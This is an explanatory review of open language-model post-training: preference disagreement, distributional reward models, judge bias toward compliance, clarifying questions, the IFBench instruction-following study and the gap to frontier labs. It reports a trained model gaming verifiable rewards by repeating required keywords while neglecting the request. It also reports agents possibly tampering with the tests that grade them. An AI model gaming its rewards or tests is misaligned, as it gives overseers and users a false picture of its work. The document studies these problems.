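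The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, which often overlapped. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Layout and unclear prompts each contributed to at least a fifth of the cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% and 24%. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on which cause applied. Still, most of the disagreement seems to reflect what people want rather than carelessness. Pyatkin draws the same conclusion in *The Limits of Preferences*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, where she attributes much of the divergence to "pluralistic viewpoints".

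Suppose four people compare the two answers to the sky prompt. Three choose the plain one, and the fourth, thinking of a child who reads science books, chooses the one about wavelengths. Developers commonly keep only the majority verdict, so this pair looks the same in training as a unanimous one, and the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between the scores grows. If they keep all four votes, the best fit is a 0.75 probability that the plain answer is preferred, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points. But the same gap could mean that everyone finds the plain answer slightly better.

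The reward models in the study were about as confident when annotators diverged as when they agreed. One trained on majority votes in MultiPref gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they diverged. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model became less confident overall but no better at telling the two cases apart.

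A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the version the team proposes, each score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, which measures how widely people's judgments spread. The difference between the scores of A and B then also follows a bell curve:

mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ × s(A) × s(B)

The correlation ρ is included because someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits the predicted shares of each verdict to the actual votes. The table shows two invented cases with the same mean difference of 1 but different spreads.

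| Predicted verdict | Standard deviation of the difference 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer much better | 16% | 40% |
| Plain answer slightly better | 68% | 20% |
| Tie | 16% | 17% |
| Technical answer better | 0% | 23% |

The right-hand column resembles the three-to-one vote because one answer has strong support but also real opposition. A developer could remove such a pair from training or treat it separately.

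On MultiPref, this model matched annotators' choices as often as an ordinary one, about 66% of the time, and was better at detecting disputes. Given a random disputed pair and a random agreed pair, it would rank the disputed one as more divisive about 62% of the time. The ordinary model would do so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how people will distribute their ratings from 1 to 5 reached 65%. Despite these gains, a filter built on either model would still misclassify many pairs.

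Language models that act as judges have the same problem. With a common judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the agreed ones. When people were split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers were refusals, those that proposed another solution won 74% of the time, while those that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71%. The judge seems to favor answers that give the user something to work with, which may be why it favors compliance.

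A model that refuses consistently in disputed cases will therefore lose points, even though many people would support its policy. The bias also fits what Goodfire found in OLMo 2's preference data, where the compliant answer to a harmful request was often labeled "better", but this doesn't prove that a model judge caused the flaw. In her workshop abstract, Pyatkin presents a way to route some comparisons to human annotators and others to AI. Disputed refusals look like good candidates for human annotation.

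### Asking for what is missing

The judges' bias also works against Pyatkin's own proposal that models ask for missing context. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge rate responses to underspecified prompts on a ten-point scale, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also found six underspecified cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts, in which a model had asked a question, and the model that asked lost five of them. Six cases are too few to prove much alone, but they are consistent with the ratings. If a reward model shares this bias, RLHF will train models not to ask for clarification.

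How much a clarifying question could help depends on what counts as underspecified. In her UC Irvine abstract, Pyatkin traces annotators' disagreements to underspecification, yet *Diverging Preferences* attributes only about a fifth of cases to it. The two claims are consistent if a prompt also counts as underspecified when it leaves open how long or how technical the answer should be. A clarifying question could then settle many of the disputes over style as well. The fourth annotator might not have objected if the model had first asked what the child already knew.

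At UC Irvine, Pyatkin suggested obtaining such context through "reinforced clarification question generation". *ClarifyDelphi*, by Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, shows how to compute a reward for such questions. One model writes a question, and another generates two answers, one that would strengthen the usual moral judgment and one that would weaken it. Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, then assigns probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good" given each answer. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more.

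Human raters then tried to think of both kinds of answer to each question, for 500 situations. They succeeded for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions and for 34% of those from the same system before reinforcement learning. A rival method generated questions with 14 different opening words and kept the one with the highest divergence, much like best-of-N sampling. Its average divergence was higher than ClarifyDelphi's, 0.259 against 0.191, but raters succeeded for only 35% of its questions. A reward model benchmark should reveal this kind of mismatch between Delphi's measure and people's judgments. Most of the people who supplied the data lived in the United States, so ClarifyDelphi's questions largely reflect American views of which details matter.

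Others are now working on the same problem. In *Solving the Specification Problem through Interaction*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li describes models that learn to infer a user's unstated preferences by asking targeted follow-up questions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences. Its rankings of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with their rankings in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their rankings after PPO, but the two other personalized benchmarks in the comparison had lower correlations on both.

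Asking the user questions is least likely to resolve disputes over refusals. A user can explain how long an answer should be, and sometimes why a suspicious request is innocent. But if the user's wish is already clear and other people object to it, asking the user again won't settle whether the model should comply.

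## How far do open efforts fall short of the leading laboratories?

Pyatkin has spoken about the limits of open work, but little of what she said is in writing. In the abstract of *Open Training Recipes for Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, she promised to be "honest about what works and what doesn't", including limitations that she and her colleagues were "still trying to figure out". She didn't name those limitations in the abstract, and she doesn't appear to have released slides or a recording. WiAIR's posts don't include her answer to the question about Claude 3.5 either.

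The clearest failure Pyatkin has reported, in a July 2025 paper with seven colleagues, concerns instructions that a program can check exactly.

### Rules the models had not practiced

A verifiable constraint is a rule about an answer that a short program can check, such as the three-sentence limit in the sky prompt. Developers usually measured how well models follow such constraints with IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 types of constraint, and even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had learned the general skill or only those 25 types. They built a new benchmark, IFBench, by writing 58 new types, some suggested by users, and attaching them to 300 real chatbot prompts that had never been public. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions,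 and another requires, for example, every fifth word to be in French.

Most models at the time, open or closed, did poorly on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench, though OpenAI's o3 did better.

To see whether training could fix it, the team wrote 29 more constraint types, kept them separate from the 58 in the test, and combined them with IFEval's. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, programs checked them, and the GRPO algorithm made answers that beat the group's average more likely. A run took about a day on eight GPUs. Training on more varied constraints helped. Prompts with up to five or six constraints worked best, although no test prompt had more than three. Models did worse when the numbers in the constraints changed between training and testing, for example when training used limits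 of 20 to 40 sentences and testing used limits of 1 to 20.

According to the paper's introduction, this training raised Tülu 3 8B from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The detailed results give the final IFBench score as 44.6 and show that the training started from Tülu's DPO version, which had scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. By either set of figures, the model improved a great deal but still failed more than half of IFBench.

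The training also made answers worse, because a model can earn the full reward while neglecting the request. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most. The prompt also required at least 972 words and several unrelated keywords, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated the keywords over and over. When GPT-4.1 rated answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, it scored the model higher before this training than after.

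As a remedy, the team proposes bringing back a reward model. If V is the reward from the checking programs and S is the reward model's score, then:

final reward = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

final reward = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

final reward = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the average score that Tülu 3's reward model gives. If each rule in the sky prompt is worth one point, a good explanation that obeys both rules earns 3, one that breaks a rule earns 2, and three sentences of nonsense without the word "light" earn 1.5. The formula therefore keeps the model answering the request partly by letting a good answer break a rule and still outscore nonsense that obeys both. The results show the same tradeoff. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses a model to judge answers to general requests.

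| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO version, before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on constraints and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but erased about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call it a good solution with slightly lower instruction following, which fits the IFEval result but not the IFBench one. They stopped the combined run after 1,100 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. They also recommend further work on mixing rewards, and acknowledge that many constraints people use in practice have no simple check.

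Scores have risen sharply since. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by another Grok model and the Chinese MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. The higher scores don't prove that models now generalize, because the 58 constraints have been public for more than a year and developers can train models on them, as they did with IFEval's. Testing for generalization would require another set of unseen constraints.

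### Where the training data comes from

To train on constraints, the team didn't need a stronger model to supply good answers, and no such model was available. For a comparison with DPO, they had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. The best, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, satisfied every constraint only 26% of the time, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama did so 21% of the time. With the same prompts, GRPO beat DPO on IFEval by 89.65 to 79.67 when both started from Tülu's DPO version, but on IFBench it led by only 30.6 to 29.3.

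Most of an open recipe relies on other developers' models. Slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* show that the answers in Tülu 3's preference data came from a pool of 22 models, including GPT-4o, the closed OpenAI model that also judged them. For Olmo 3, Ai2 built some preference pairs from a larger and a smaller model, as Geng and colleagues had proposed, but for the Instruct version it also used pairs judged by GPT-4.1, another closed OpenAI model. Nathan Lambert, who had recently left Ai2, said in a June 2026 conversation for his newsletter Interconnects, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, that the SFT data for Olmo 3 was also largely the output of Qwen and DeepSeek models.

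Generating training data with open-weight models instead of a closed one makes the data easier to reproduce, since anyone can keep a copy of Qwen, whereas OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o. But the history of the data is still not fully open. If Olmo 3 picked up a habit from Qwen's answers, a researcher could trace it to those answers but not to what caused it in Alibaba's training.

For reinforcement learning, the problem is a shortage of tasks. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that developers found most of their early training text on the web, where people had put it for other reasons. There was no comparable stock of tasks. A task needs an environment for the model to act in, tools, a record of what someone wanted, and a grader that decides whether they got it. It must also start from the same state every time, because the model learns from repeated attempts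 at it.

Software comes closest, since programmers already save old versions of their code, describe the changes they want, and write tests. Even there, the yield is small. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects, according to Hall. Only 11,407 came with both a stated problem and a changed test. About 80% of those wouldn't run properly, which left 2,294 usable tasks, or roughly 2.5% of the original set. OpenAI then paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions and unfair tests. The cleaned-up set had 500 tasks, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

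SWE-bench is a test, but building training tasks of this kind takes the same work on a much larger scale. A rule like "exactly three sentences" can be checked with a few lines of code and no preserved software environment, which helps explain why a small team could write its training constraints by hand. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that other young laboratories get around the shortage by buying closed datasets from brokers and hiring engineers to build private training systems. An open project could perhaps afford to buy the datasets, but it couldn't publish them.

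### From three stages to many specialists

In November 2024 the gap looked small. In its developers' tests, Tülu 3 scored higher than Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 and two of the smaller closed models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ai2 wrote that Tülu 3 "closes the gap between open and closed fine-tuning recipes". This claim was about methods, and the best closed models were still ahead. Early in 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* that open post-training still could not match GPT-4, although researchers now understood much better what it would take.

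The methods diverged in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose developers had made large-scale reinforcement learning the center of post-training. Ai2 responded by adding reasoning to its existing three stages, an approach Lambert considers easier but with a lower ceiling. He told Timbers that Olmo 3 was pushing against the limits of Ai2's organizational capacity. He thinks leading laboratories can run more complicated recipes partly because they can assign a team to each piece.

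The recipes of 2026 depend on that division of labor. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and tool use in a single run tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. Many developers now train a separate specialist for each area, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merge the specialists into one general model. The most prominent way to merge them is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash. The general model, or student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The relevant specialist, or teacher, then supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training reduces the difference between the two, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

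difference = sum over tokens of P(student) × log(P(student) / P(teacher))

Suppose that partway through an answer to the sky prompt, the student gives "light" and "sunshine" a 50% chance each, while a teacher trained on constraints gives "light" 10% and "sunshine" 90%. The difference is about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. This method corrects the student at the word where it was about to go wrong, whereas RLVR would only mark the answer as failed at the end.

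DeepSeek's V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten teachers. Microsoft instead merged three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 by training on their written answers, then ran more reinforcement learning. NVIDIA found that it could not directly merge teachers from very different training pipelines, probably because the student's answers were unlike the data those teachers had been trained on.

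All this takes far more computing power than the constraint experiments did. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, which Lambert presented at Cornell University in November 2026, includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute (Lambert, 2026). By that estimate, post-training and reinforcement learning take up 55% of it in late 2026, up from 5% at the start of 2024, while pretraining has fallen from 67% to 7%. One reason is the length of the tasks. In a day of training at Microsoft, the median attempt at an instruction-following task took two minutes and one turn, while the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

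Lambert warned in the same talk that complete post-training at the frontier "is rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", and compared the situation to pretraining in early 2023. He thinks money and commitment can solve the problem. He now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for post-training research, so he has a reason to argue for funding. But he was just as pessimistic when he left Ai2, writing in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and that the gap was growing.

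The best recent measurement comes from Marin, an open project whose contributors publish their data, code and experiments as they go. In October 2026 it released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters that uses about two billion of them for each token. Feuer, who works on Marin's post-training, estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. On Marin's own tests, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, had 8.93. The two are about level, since a difference would have to exceed 4.14 to be statistically meaningful.

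That estimate doesn't include any gap between those open-weight models and the best closed ones, or account for the advantage of size. It may also overstate how much worse the open recipe is. When Marin adjusted for compute, Snowball had the best average rank, though its lead over the runner-up wasn't statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind such adjustments immature, but the result suggests that much of Snowball's lag comes from having less compute, not from poorer methods.

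### Which limits matter for research

A model's low score does little harm to experiments on it. Goodfire traced the loss of refusals in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model far from the frontier, and a better score would not have made the preference data more informative. In *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert describes the institute's best work as research infrastructure that lets outsiders ask very specific questions about training. He mentions visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo. For those students, a model that is a year behind but comes with every checkpoint is more useful than a better model without checkpoints.

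Dependence on other models is more damaging, because it limits how far back researchers can trace a cause. It matters less when they are studying which preference pairs weaken refusals, since they can take the answers in those pairs as given. But if they ask why Olmo 3 reasons as it does, they may find that the explanation lies in Qwen or DeepSeek.

A harder problem is whether open models still go through the kind of training that other developers now use. Much of the published work on Tülu and OLMo concerns DPO. Timbers told Interconnects readers that most leading recipes have dropped DPO and that developers now feed preferences into the reinforcement-learning stage as a reward. Bad labels could still do harm there, since a reward model trained to prefer compliance would reward it, but the size of the effect and the best fix could be quite different. Timbers also suspects that the change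 is partly fashion, because NVIDIA saw large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in an earlier Nemotron model. If he is right, some of the older findings may become relevant again.

Outside researchers have too few tasks and too little compute to study some behavior at all. The flower-shop failure appeared in a day of training on eight GPUs, and any laboratory that rewards checkable rules can look for it. But an agent that works for 93 minutes can go wrong in ways that a single answer cannot, such as by tampering with the tests meant to grade it. To study how training produces such behavior, outsiders need realistic tasks and enough compute to run them thousands of times. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists open reinforcement-learning environments among the most neglected research questions, along with how training shapes a model's character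 and how that affects safety.

Companies could remove some of these obstacles without releasing everything. NVIDIA published many datasets with Nemotron 3 Ultra and described its teacher models at length, but Lambert and Timbers wanted it to release the teachers themselves. With those and the student model from before the merger, a university group could study the distillation stage on its own, without first paying to train ten specialist models.
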